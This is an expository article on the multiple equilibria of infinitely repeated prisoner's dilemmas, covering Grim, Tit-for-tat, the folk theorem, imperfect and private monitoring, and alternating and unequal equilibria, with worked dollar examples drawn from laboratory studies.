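# Multiple equilibria in infinitely repeated games and what selects among them

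## Repeated games and the strategies played in them

A repeated game is a model of people, firms or states that face the same decision together many times and can see what happened before. For example, two petrol stations on the same road set their prices every morning, or two countries decide each year whether to keep tariffs low. Game theorists call the single decision the stage game, and they study what changes when the same players expect to meet again. A player who exploits a partner today may be punished tomorrow, and that prospect can make cooperation worthwhile even for someone who cares only about their own payoff. Cooperation may still fail, since two players who each expect the other always to defect have good reason to defect in every round.

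Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma as the stage game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, John Nash's 1950 doctoral dissertation already contained a game with this structure as the second of six examples, though Nash gave it no particular emphasis. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who also studied the game early on, discussed their ideas with Nash. He sent written comments on a draft of Flood's 1952 report, which addressed the awkward observation that sophisticated subjects who played a repeated version had not followed the equilibrium strategy of unconditional defection.

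### One round

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R; if both defect, each receives the punishment payoff P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many definitions also require 2R > T + S, so that two players who take turns exploiting each other earn less in total than two who always cooperate.

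A convenient set of numbers comes from Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, an experiment whose two-player baseline had 60 subjects playing for these amounts per round:

| Own move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $20 (normalised: 1) | $2 (normalised: −1) |
| Defect | $29 (normalised: 2) | $11 (normalised: 0) |

The normalised figures come from subtracting P from every payoff and dividing the result by R − P, here $9. Mutual cooperation is then always worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A lone defector earns 1 + g, where g = (T − R)/(R − P) is the temptation gain, and a lone cooperator earns −ℓ, where ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P) is the sucker's loss. With the dollar amounts above, g = ℓ = 1.

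Under general assumptions about utility, this rescaling should not affect how people play, and experimental data support this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the choices of 2,415 subjects from fifteen experimental papers and tested whether the scale of the original payoffs, or the amount subtracted from them, helped predict cooperation after controlling for g and ℓ. Neither had a significant effect in any of the three stages of the sessions examined.

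In a single round, a player whose partner cooperates earns $29 by defecting and $20 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns $11 by defecting and $2 by cooperating. Defection is better either way, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices in which each player's choice is a best reply to the other's. Each player earns $11, but each would have earned $20 if both had cooperated.

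### A known last round

Suppose the same two people play the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds and know that there will be exactly ten. In round ten, both defect whatever happened earlier, because there are no later rounds in which to reward or punish anyone. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they defect then too, since cooperating cannot lead to cooperation in round ten. The same reasoning carries back to round one, and it would do so even with a thousand rounds. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, goes through this backward induction and adds that every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma leads to defection in every round.

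Cooperation breaks down in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds more because the stage game has a single equilibrium than because there is a last round. Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Repeated Games*, show this with a stage game in which each player has three moves and there are two equilibria, one giving each player 5 and the other giving each 3. A third outcome gives each player 8 but is not an equilibrium, because either could switch and get 9. If the game is played twice, the players can still get 8 each in the first round by agreeing to play the better equilibrium in the second round if both cooperate and the worse one if either cheats. Keeping the agreement earns a player 8 + 5 = 13, and cheating earns 9 + 3 = 12. The prisoner's dilemma has no second equilibrium that players could use to punish cheating in this way.

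The backward argument depends on what players in round nine would expect of round ten, and philosophers have asked why two people who had cooperated for eight rounds should still expect each other to defect. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) restores the argument by reading its assumptions subjunctively, so that the players are rational and well informed and would still be so if play had gone differently. The paper concedes that little follows for ordinary, imperfect players.

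In experiments, people in finitely repeated games often cooperate early on and stop towards the end. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe this final collapse as a hallmark of such games. Still, a known end tends to reduce cooperation. In a 2005 experiment, Dal Bó found significantly less cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length than in those with a random ending and the same expected length. Engle-Warnick and Slonim found a similar effect in a trust game after subjects had gained experience, although a later public-goods experiment showed no difference in average contributions.

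### Discounting and random endings

The backward argument needs a last round to start from, and an infinitely repeated game has none. The players must then compare endless streams of payoffs, usually with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth z = 1 + δ + δ² + … in total. Since z = 1 + δz, the total equals 1/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.75, mutual cooperation in every round at $20 a round is worth 20/0.25 = $80, and mutual defection in every round at $11 a round is worth $44. Theorists often multiply such totals by 1 − δ to get an average per round.

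Players may discount future payoffs because they are impatient or because the relationship may end. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, round t takes place with probability δ^(t−1), so the expected total payoff equals the discounted sum. With δ = 0.75, a supergame (one run with the same partner) lasts four rounds on average, and only about 13 per cent of supergames go beyond seven. However long the partners have played, they can expect three more rounds after the current one. Roth and Murnighan introduced this random ending in laboratory experiments in 1978, and it remains the standard method. Subjects seem to understand it. When Dal Bó asked them how many rounds to expect at δ = 0.75, 56 per cent answered four, and the average guess was 3.81.

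The equivalence between impatience and a random ending holds for risk-neutral players. A risk-averse player who is paid the sum of all rounds values that uncertain sum at less than its expected amount. *Payment schemes in random-termination experimental games* considers paying only for the last round instead. Round t is the last with probability (1 − δ)δ^(t−1), so a player who maximises expected utility also maximises the discounted average of utilities, whatever their attitude to risk. Experimenters compared the two payment methods and found no difference in how subjects behaved.

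Subjects behave differently under discounting than under random ending. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, held δ at 0.75 and varied how they produced it. The standard method ends the game at random from the first round. In another version, subjects played four certain rounds whose payoffs shrank by a quarter each time, followed by a random ending, which raised the expected length from four rounds to seven. For risk-neutral players, the conditions for a cooperative equilibrium are the same in both. The standard method produced the most cooperation, and more subjects defected throughout in the longer version. Laboratory results obtained with random endings are therefore a somewhat uncertain guide to long-lived players who care less about the distant future.

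### Strategies

A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that assigns a move to every possible history, the record of what both players have done so far. When each player has two moves, each round has four possible outcomes, so there is one history before round one (the empty one), four before round two and sixteen before round three. A strategy for three rounds must specify a move for each of these 21 histories, so there are 2²¹, or roughly two million, strategies. If the game has no last round, the number of strategies is infinite.

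Three simple strategies appear most often in the literature. An Always Defect player defects in every round, regardless of history. A Grim player cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever. A Tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round, then copies the partner's previous move.

Grim and Tit-for-tat are often impossible to tell apart from observed play. Paired with themselves or each other, they cooperate in every round. Against a partner who always defects, both cooperate in the first round and defect from then on. They differ after an isolated defection. If one of two Grim players defects once, cooperation ends permanently. If one of two Tit-for-tat players does so, the partner defects in the next round, and the two take turns defecting from then on.

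Experimenters see subjects' moves but not the rules behind them, which makes it hard to find out which strategies people use. One method is to list candidate strategies and estimate the share of each, along with the rate of mistakes, that makes the recorded choices most likely. Another is to ask subjects to write down a complete plan. Dal Bó and Fréchette collected results from both methods for 17 combinations of payoffs and δ. Always Defect, Grim and Tit-for-tat together accounted for a majority of strategies in 15 of the combinations, and for at least 70 per cent in 11.

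### Equilibrium, and what it leaves open

As in a one-shot game, two strategies in a repeated game form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other. But a best reply only has to be optimal on the path that play actually takes, so an equilibrium can include empty threats. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* gives the example of a chain store that faces possible competitors in one market after another. "Always fight" by the store and "never enter" by the competitors form a Nash equilibrium, because nobody enters and the store never has to fight. Yet if a competitor did enter, fighting would cost the store more than accommodating it, and in the last market the store would have no reason to fight.

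Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a refinement due to Reinhard Selten, closes the gap by requiring strategies to be best replies to each other after every possible history, including those that should never occur. Slantchev considers a "naïve" version of Grim in which a player punishes only the partner's defections and ignores their own. If Ann and Bob both play this version and Bob alone defects in round one, Ann will defect forever after. Because Ann did not defect in round one, the strategy requires Bob to cooperate in round two, which earns him $2 when defecting would earn $11. The strategy is not a best reply after that history, so the pair of strategies is not subgame perfect, although it can still be a Nash equilibrium. Under the original Grim, Bob's own defection also commits him to defecting forever. Both players then defect, and neither can do better against a partner who will always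 defect.

When players discount the future, a pair of strategies is subgame perfect if, after every history, no player gains by deviating once and then returning to their strategy. This avoids having to check every alternative strategy, which would be impractical. For grim, only two kinds of history need checking, those in which both players have always cooperated and all others.

With g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.75, a pair of Grim players is in subgame-perfect equilibrium, and so is a pair who always defect. The Grim players can expect $80 each, and the defectors $44. Other equilibria exist too, and the results known as the folk theorem show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any payoffs above what each can guarantee alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote economists who were not entirely happy with this abundance. Jean Tirole called it "an embarrassment of riches" in 1988, and in 1993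 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin found the theory of repeated games "somewhat disappointing" because it "does not make sharp predictions".

Showing that an equilibrium exists does not show that anyone will play it. Applied work has often assumed that players settle on an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone, which Tirole described as natural for firms that collude without talking. Laboratory evidence goes against this assumption. By their seventh supergame, 49 per cent of the subjects in Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data opened with cooperation in games where mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent in games where it could not. The existence of a cooperative equilibrium therefore matters, but about half the subjects still began by defecting when one existed, and the rate of initial cooperation varied greatly from game to game.

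People play different strategies even in the same repeated game. In 2008 Dreber, Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak published an experiment that included a session with g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.75, in which 22 subjects played up to 27 supergames. An estimated 40 per cent of them played Tit-for-tat, 30 per cent Always Defect, 21 per cent Grim and 9 per cent a suspicious form of Tit-for-tat that opens with defection. They all faced the same payoffs and the same odds of another round, so a subject could not deduce a new partner's strategy from either.

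## Why lasting cooperation and permanent defection can both be equilibria

### Always Defect

Suppose Ann and Bob play for the dollar amounts introduced above, and Ann expects Bob to defect in every round whatever she does. If she cooperates today, she earns $2 instead of the $11 she would earn by defecting, and she gains nothing later in return because Bob will defect anyway. The same is true after every history, so Always Defect is a best reply to itself throughout the game, and it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for both players to use it.

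Permanent defection is an equilibrium whatever the discount factor, because even someone who cares about next year as much as today gains nothing by cooperating with a partner who will defect regardless. In university lecture notes, Modica (2025) proves more generally that in any repeated game, with or without a last round, playing an equilibrium of the stage game every time is subgame perfect. Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can therefore add equilibria, but permanent defection remains one.

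### Grim

Now suppose Bob plays Grim, and take the normalised payoffs. If Ann keeps cooperating, she earns 1 in every round, or 1/(1 − δ) in total. If she defects, she earns 1 + g today. Bob then defects forever, so the best she can do afterwards is to defect as well and earn 0. She has no reason to defect if

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 1 ≥ (1 + g)(1 − δ), which rearranges to

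δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

In the running example g = 1, so the threshold for δ is 0.5. At δ = 0.75, cooperating forever is worth $80 to Ann, while defecting is worth $62 ($29 now and $33 later). At δ = 0.5, both plans are worth $40. At δ = 0.4, defecting is better, since it is worth $36.33 and cooperating is worth $33.33.

If Ann cannot gain by defecting in round one, she cannot gain by defecting later, because she faces the same comparison even after nine rounds of cooperation. Once anyone has defected, both Grim players defect in every later round whatever happens, which is the Always Defect equilibrium. Both playing Grim is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least g/(1 + g).

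This threshold does not depend on the sucker's loss ℓ, because Ann is certain that Bob plays Grim and so never has to consider what she would lose by cooperating with a defector.

No other strategy can sustain cooperation in every round at a lower δ than Grim can. After defecting, Ann can get at least 0 per round by continuing to defect, and a Grim partner holds her to exactly 0, so no strategy can punish her more harshly. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a version of the game in which the threshold is also one half. When δ is below 0.5, the only equilibrium of that game is defection in every round. At exactly 0.5, many more equilibria appear, including Grim.

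### Why each expectation sustains itself

The table shows Ann's discounted total at δ = 0.75 when she and Bob each play Grim or Always Defect.

| Ann's strategy | Bob plays Grim | Bob plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | $80 | $35 |
| Always Defect | $62 | $44 |

Ann should play Grim if she expects Bob to play Grim, and Always Defect if she expects him to play Always Defect. In either case, defecting earns her $9 more in the current round, but it changes what Bob does afterwards only if he is playing Grim.

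Bob is in the same position, so each player's best strategy depends on what they expect of the other. This makes the repeated game resemble a coordination game, like choosing which side of the road to drive on, and Dal Bó and Fréchette describe infinitely repeated games with a high enough δ in these terms. Unlike the drivers, Ann and Bob both prefer one outcome, lasting cooperation. Each would gain $36 if both switched from Always Defect to Grim, but Ann would lose $9 if she switched alone.

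Two Grim players expect cooperation and two Always Defect players expect defection. Each pair observes what it expects in every round, so nothing the players see corrects their expectations. Neither defector finds out whether the other would have kept cooperating with a cooperative partner, because neither cooperates. They could defect for years even if each would gladly have played Grim against a Grim player.

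### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat has a weaker claim to being an equilibrium than Grim does, although it seems a gentler way to sustain cooperation because a player who has defected can restore it by cooperating again.

If Bob plays Tit-for-tat, Ann can exploit him in two basic ways. She can defect forever, which earns her 1 + g once and 0 thereafter. This is what she would earn against Grim, and it fails to pay if δ ≥ g/(1 + g). She can also defect once and then cooperate, taking Bob's retaliation in the next round before cooperation resumes. Over those two rounds she earns 1 + g − δℓ, against 1 + δ from cooperating in both. Defecting once therefore fails to pay if

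δ ≥ g/(1 + ℓ).

Repeating the trick every other round leads to the same condition, and since Bob's next move depends only on Ann's last one, she has no cleverer plan. Two Tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium if δ is at least as large as both g/(1 + g) and g/(1 + ℓ). When the sucker's loss is smaller than the temptation gain, g/(1 + ℓ) is the larger number, because being punished for one round costs little. Some of the payoffs in Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled experiments show how far apart the two strategies can be:

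| g | ℓ | Smallest δ for a Grim equilibrium | Smallest δ for a Tit-for-tat Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Experimenters have used the payoffs in the bottom two rows with δ = 0.75. At that value, two players using Grim are in equilibrium, but two using Tit-for-tat are not, because a player facing Tit-for-tat would earn more by defecting in alternate rounds.

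With g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.75, Tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium, but its threat to punish defection is not credible. Suppose Bob defects once by mistake. If Ann retaliates, the two take turns defecting from then on, and she earns $29, $2, $29, $2 and so on, a discounted total of about $69.71. If she cooperates instead, both cooperate from then on, and her discounted total is $80. She does better not to punish, and a partner who knows this has no reason to fear punishment.

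The general condition follows from checking each kind of history. After Bob's lone defection, Ann is willing to punish only if δ ≤ g/(1 + ℓ), while the Nash condition requires δ ≥ g/(1 + ℓ), so δ must equal g/(1 + ℓ). Bob must also be willing to cooperate while Ann punishes him, instead of continuing to defect, which requires δ ≥ ℓ/(1 + g). After both have defected, tit-for-tat has them defect forever, and neither player should gain by cooperating and setting off the alternating pattern, which requires δ ≤ ℓ/(1 + g). So δ must also equal ℓ/(1 + g), and both equalities can hold only when g = ℓ and δ = g/(1 + g).

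*A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kalai, Samet and Stanford, 1988) gives a shorter argument for this result. If Bob's strategy from now on is the same after two different histories, Ann's best reply must earn her the same payoff after both. A Tit-for-tat player looks only at the partner's last move, so this is true of many histories, and the resulting equations fix the payoffs. With g = ℓ = 1, the equations hold only when δ = 0.5. At that value every sequence of moves is an equally good reply to Tit-for-tat, and Kalai and colleagues call the resulting equilibrium "accidental".

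They also proved a more general result about strategies that, like Tit-for-tat, respond only to the partner's past moves. If at least one player uses such a strategy, and the pair of strategies remains subgame perfect when the other player's discount factor changes slightly, then both players defect in every round. The result doesn't apply to Grim because Grim players also respond to their own defections, so Ann never has to punish someone who is offering to cooperate.

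The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose computer tournaments brought Tit-for-tat much of its fame, studied the conditions under which no strategy can beat the population average when everyone else plays Tit-for-tat. This property is close to Nash equilibrium and does not require threats to be credible. Lack of credibility may matter little to people in the laboratory. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy in the session with g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.75 described earlier, and its lack of credibility shows only after an isolated defection.

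### The folk theorem

Grim and Always Defect lead to two points in a much larger set of equilibrium payoffs. On a graph of Ann's average payoff per round against Bob's, in normalised units, the four possible outcomes of a round are the points (1, 1), (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (0, 0). By moving between these outcomes over time, for instance by taking turns, the players can reach or closely approach any point in the four-sided figure with these corners. Theorists call such payoffs feasible.

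Each player can also guarantee at least their minmax value, the lowest payoff that others can force on a player who replies as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst Bob can do to Ann is defect, and her best reply is to defect too, so her minmax value is 0, or $11. Payoffs that give every player at least the minmax value are individually rational. Removing all other payoffs leaves a region with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.5). At (1.5, 0), Ann earns an average of $24.50 a round and Bob earns $11. Both players cooperate in half of the rounds, and Ann defects while Bob cooperates in the other half.

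No equilibrium payoff can lie outside the region, since a player who expected less than the minmax value would do better by always defecting. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) call this obvious in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*. More surprisingly, if players are patient enough, almost every payoff inside the region is an equilibrium payoff.

Game theorists knew a version of this in the 1950s, before anyone had published it, so it became known as the folk theorem. A background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics credits Robert Aumann, one of that year's two laureates, with showing that non-cooperative game theory could analyse long-run interaction comprehensively. In the early version, players follow a path that yields the target payoffs, and if one of them deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax value forever. For δ close to 1, a gain in one round is small next to a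 loss in all later rounds, so nobody deviates. This establishes a Nash equilibrium but leaves open whether the other players would carry out the punishment, which may hurt them too.

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, avoided the problem by using a milder punishment. After a deviation, players return to an equilibrium of the stage game and stay there. Carrying this out requires no sacrifice, because everyone in a stage-game equilibrium is already playing a best reply. As Fudenberg and Maskin note, Friedman wrote only about Nash equilibria, but his strategies are also subgame perfect.

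In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is both the stage-game equilibrium and the harshest possible punishment, so Friedman's method covers every point in the region that gives both players more than 0. In many other games, the other players can push a player's payoff below its stage-game equilibrium level, so his method leaves out part of the region. For example, when two firms choose how much to produce, reverting to the stage-game equilibrium cannot support an outcome in which one firm leads and the other adjusts to it and earns less than in that equilibrium. The second firm would earn more under the punishment, so the threat would not deter it from deviating.

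To cover the rest of the region, players must have a reason to carry out punishments that lower their own payoffs. Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, solved this for players who do not discount. In their solution, players punish a deviator just long enough to wipe out the gain from deviating. They also punish anyone who fails to punish, anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin showed why this can break down under discounting. In one of their examples, the punisher loses 2 in each round of punishment while the victim gets 0. Others must threaten the punisher with a longer punishment, and whoever imposes that one must face one that is longer still. Distant rounds hardly count when players discount, so lengthening a punishment eventually adds almost nothing to its severity, and some threat in the sequence becomes too weak.

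For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin found a way round this. After any deviation, both players minmax each other for a fixed number of rounds and then go back to the original path. If either breaks off early, the punishment starts again, so breaking off only delays the return. In the prisoner's dilemma this amounts to a few rounds of mutual defection in place of Grim's permanent one. At δ = 0.75 with the running payoffs, Ann gains $9 by defecting once. One round of punishment costs her 0.75 × $9 = $6.75 in present value, which is too little to deter her, but two rounds cost her $11.81. Cooperation with a two-round punishment is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium. (Whether Ann and Bob would agree to call the punishment off is a separate question about communication.)

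With three or more players, it may be impossible for everyone to minmax everyone else at the same time. Fudenberg and Maskin instead have the others minmax the deviator for a while, then reward each punisher with a slightly higher average payoff. This works only if the players can reward a punisher without rewarding the deviator by the same amount. It fails in their example of three players who always receive identical payoffs, where each has a minmax value of 0 but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them less than 1/4 on average. The theorem therefore requires the set of individually rational payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, though two-player games are exempt.

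Strategies like these can become very complicated, since there are infinitely many possible deviations to answer. But Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that any path a pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium can sustain can also be sustained with just n + 1 paths, where n is the number of players. Players start on one path, and each player has a punishment path that begins whenever that player deviates, regardless of the size of the deviation. If players deviate from their own punishment, it begins again.

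The result depends on every player having a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium under discounting. If some threat deters Ann, her worst equilibrium will too, so it can replace every threat against her. Abreu writes that there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst equilibrium for both players is permanent defection. Grim therefore has permanent cooperation as its starting path and permanent defection as the punishment path for each player. This is why a single comparison, 1/(1 − δ) against 1 + g, was enough to find the lowest δ that supports cooperation.

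### What shrinks the set

The folk theorem assumes that players are very patient and see each other's moves exactly. Relaxing these assumptions can eliminate many of the cooperative equilibria. Permanent defection always remains an equilibrium, because defecting is the best response to an opponent who always defects, however patient the players are and whatever they observe.

When players are so impatient that δ is below g/(1 + g), no equilibrium involves cooperation in every round. With some payoffs, they can still take turns cooperating at a slightly lower δ, but when δ is low enough, permanent defection is the only equilibrium.

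Noise can limit cooperation when players cannot observe each other's moves directly. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two firms that see only whether the market price is high or low. The price is high with probability 0.9 if both cooperate by restricting their output, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both do. The firms cannot tell from a low price who defected, so they cannot punish one and reward the other. They must respond to low prices in a way that lowers both their payoffs, and low prices occur one time in ten even when both have cooperated. The firms can still sustain some cooperation, but however patient they are, their payoffs stay below those of full cooperation.

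Noise alone does not cause this loss. In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem for public signals that let players distinguish statistically between one player's deviation and another's. The example has only two signals, too few to make this distinction.

#### Many players

In a large group, one person's defection may hardly change what the others observe. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measured this with differential privacy, a condition that computer scientists developed to protect personal data. If one player changes their move, the probability of any set of signals can rise to at most e^ε times its original value, plus γ. When ε and γ are close to 0, the signals reveal almost nothing about any individual.

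A short calculation shows what this does to threats. Scale the stage-game payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Others can punish a player only by responding to signals, and the player's move changes the probabilities of those signals very little. By defecting, the player can therefore lower their own average future payoff by at most e^ε − 1 + γ. In equilibrium that loss must outweigh whatever they gain today, so nobody can be passing up a one-round gain larger than

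δ/(1 − δ) × (e^ε − 1 + γ).

With δ = 0.75, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0, this comes to about 0.03, or 3 per cent of the payoff range. Every move in an equilibrium must then be nearly a best reply in the current round. In a large group whose members each gain substantially by defecting, almost all equilibrium moves are therefore defections.

Pai and colleagues' result is consistent with the folk theorems because it keeps δ fixed while the group grows and the signals become less revealing, whereas the folk theorems keep the game fixed and let δ approach 1. The factor δ/(1 − δ) grows without limit as players become more patient, so for any given group and signals, enough patience makes the bound too loose to be useful. The outcome therefore depends on whether the players are patient enough for the size of the group. The result also depends on noise, because if everyone saw every move exactly, even a group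 of a million could detect and punish a single defector.

#### Private signals

When Ann and Bob each receive their own noisy signal about the other, they may disagree about whether anyone has defected. Suppose both plan to cooperate until they see a bad signal and to defect from then on, and their signals are independent given their moves. Ann cooperates in round one and receives a bad signal. If the plan is an equilibrium, she is sure that Bob cooperated, so the signal must be an error. She also learns nothing from it about what Bob saw. She therefore expects him to behave as he would have if her signal had been good, and has no reason to behave differently herself. But if Ann ignores bad signals, Bob can defect without being punished.

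Hitoshi Matsushima turned this reasoning into a theorem in 1991. If players do not randomise and ignore information that doesn't help predict the other's future play, their only equilibrium is to play the stage-game equilibrium in every round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means always defecting.

Randomising can sustain cooperation despite private noise. If Ann's future payoff is the same whether she punishes or forgives, she is willing to base her choice on the signal, which gives Bob a reason to cooperate. Several theorists built cooperative equilibria of this kind, and in 2004 Matsushima proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals. According to Pai and colleagues, Takuo Sugaya later extended folk theorems to private monitoring much more generally. Private noise therefore rules out cooperation only when players do not randomise, or cannot do so precisely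 enough.

#### One strategy for every high discount factor

Ann must be exactly indifferent between punishing and forgiving, and whether she is depends on δ. Few people know δ exactly, because it depends on how long a relationship will last and what interest rates will be. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore ask which equilibria use strategies that remain best replies at every δ above some level. They call these Blackwell equilibria, after David Blackwell, who introduced the same requirement for single-person decision problems in 1962.

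The requirement almost eliminates randomising. Suppose Ann randomises between two moves and is indifferent between them at every δ in some interval. The difference between the moves' values is a power series in δ, whose coefficients are the differences in payoff in the current round, the next round and so on. A power series that equals 0 throughout an interval has only zero coefficients, a fact Kalai and colleagues had also used against Tit-for-tat. The two moves must therefore give Ann the same payoff in every round, including the current one. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a strictly higher payoff in the current round, so a player in a Blackwell equilibrium with perfect monitoring never randomises.

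Requiring a pair of strategies to remain an equilibrium at every high δ rules out little when players see each other's moves. A Grim pair meets this requirement because it is an equilibrium at every δ from g/(1 + g) upwards, and an Always Defect pair meets it too. In the prisoner's dilemma, any feasible payoffs above 0 for both players remain possible. In other games the set of equilibrium payoffs can shrink, because punishers sometimes need to randomise to hold a player to the minmax value. Cavounidis and colleagues give an example in which a partner who knows δ can hold a player to 1/2, but a partner whose strategy must work for all high δ can force the payoff down only to 3/4.

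Public signals make the requirement more restrictive. In the two-firm example, the firms could do slightly better than any pure strategies allow by sometimes defecting at random. When one firm is defecting, the other's defection lowers the chance of a high price from 0.8 to 0.1, so occasional defections make cheating easier to detect. But a firm will randomise only if it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and no single strategy keeps the firms indifferent across a range of discount factors. The more limited cooperation that firms can sustain without randomising still meets the requirement.

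When signals are private and independent, cooperation depends entirely on players being indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that if every signal can occur after any moves, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round, however patient the players are. They describe independence as a special condition that most monitoring structures do not satisfy. They have no corresponding result for private signals in general, where a bad signal may also give Ann information about what Bob saw.

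## Alternating, unequal and randomised equilibria

### Taking turns

Ann and Bob could also take turns. In round one Ann defects while Bob cooperates, in round two they swap roles, and so on. If either breaks the pattern, both defect forever.

The player with a reason to break it is the one whose turn it is to cooperate. Suppose this is Bob. He earns −ℓ now and 1 + g in the next round, and these two payoffs then repeat. If he defects instead, he earns 0 now and 0 in every later round, because Ann will defect from then on. He is willing to cooperate if −ℓ + δ(1 + g) ≥ 0, that is, if

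δ ≥ ℓ/(1 + g).

When it is Ann's turn to defect, she already earns the highest payoff possible in a single round, and cooperating would only trigger the punishment. Turn-taking is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever the condition holds.

With g = ℓ = 1 the threshold is 0.5. At δ = 0.75, Ann's discounted average per round is (1 + g − δℓ)/(1 + δ) = 1.25/1.75, or about 0.71, and Bob's is (δ(1 + g) − ℓ)/(1 + δ) = 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29. In dollars, Ann averages $17.43 a round and Bob $13.57, both more than the $11 from permanent defection and less than the $20 from lasting cooperation. Alternation, permanent defection and lasting cooperation are all equilibria at this δ, and so is alternation with Bob defecting first.

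The threshold for mutual cooperation, g/(1 + g), has the same denominator, so turn-taking is possible at a lower δ than mutual cooperation when ℓ is smaller than g, and needs a higher δ when ℓ is larger. In a given round, a player gives up g by cooperating with a cooperator and ℓ by cooperating with a defector.

Turn-taking can also earn the two players more in total than mutual cooperation, but only if g − ℓ exceeds 1, because together they earn 1 + g − ℓ in each round of turn-taking and 2 in each round of mutual cooperation. The condition 2R > T + S rules this out. When g − ℓ does exceed 1, the player who cooperates first still has to wait a round for the good payoff, and earns more than under mutual cooperation only if δ is greater than (1 + ℓ)/g.

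### Equilibria that favour one player

Discounting makes turn-taking slightly unequal, but other equilibria are unequal by design. In one, Ann defects in round one while Bob cooperates, and then both cooperate forever, again under the threat of permanent defection. Bob loses ℓ once and then earns 1 in every round, which is at least as good for him as defecting from the start if δ ≥ ℓ/(1 + ℓ). In the running example Ann averages 1.25 and Bob 0.5. Bob does better here than if he went first in turn-taking, even though Ann never cooperates while he defects.

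How far can this go? Stahl (1991), in *The Graph of Prisoners' Dilemma Supergame Payoffs as a Function of the Discount Factor*, mapped the payoffs that equilibria can support at each δ. The map allows players to condition their moves on a shared random signal, such as a coin that both see before each round. Leaving aside players who also randomise privately, the map grows in a few steps, and the order of the steps depends on g and ℓ:

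- With g = ℓ = 1, only the payoffs of permanent defection are possible below δ = 0.5. At 0.5 every feasible payoff that gives each player at least 0 becomes possible at once.
- With g = 1.17 and ℓ = 0.83, turn-taking becomes possible at 0.38, and mutual cooperation, along with the rest of the region, at 0.54.
- With g = 0.83 and ℓ = 1.17, mutual cooperation comes first, at 0.45, and at first the players can only earn equal amounts. By 0.54 they can reach the whole region.

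Without the shared coin, more patience can lower the most that one player can earn in an efficient equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player could earn more without the other earning less. Mailath, Obara and Sekiguchi (2000) studied this maximum for the game with g = ℓ = 1 in *The Maximum Efficient Equilibrium Payoff in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. At δ = 0.5 the maximum is 1.5, the most that is feasible if the other player gets at least 0. It falls to 1.4 at δ = 0.6 and 1.3 at δ = 0.7, then returns to 1.5 at about δ = 0.707.

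This happens because Ann can exploit Bob only for whole rounds. At δ = 0.5, if Ann defects once and both cooperate afterwards, later cooperation exactly makes up for Bob's loss. At δ = 0.6 it more than makes up for it, but Bob would not accept a second round of exploitation, so Ann cannot take the surplus. At δ = 0.707 he will just tolerate two rounds. The problem would disappear if the players could toss a coin to decide whether the second round takes place. Between 0.707 and 0.75 Ann's maximum payoff depends erratically on the exact value of δ, and from 0.75 upwards it is always 1.5.

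The running example is exactly on that boundary. In its most unequal efficient equilibrium, Bob cooperates in every round, while Ann defects in rounds 1, 2, 6 and 17 and occasionally after that.

| Equilibrium at δ = 0.75 | Ann's average per round | Bob's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent defection | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| Turn-taking, Ann defects first | $17.43 | $13.57 |
| Lasting cooperation | $20.00 | $20.00 |
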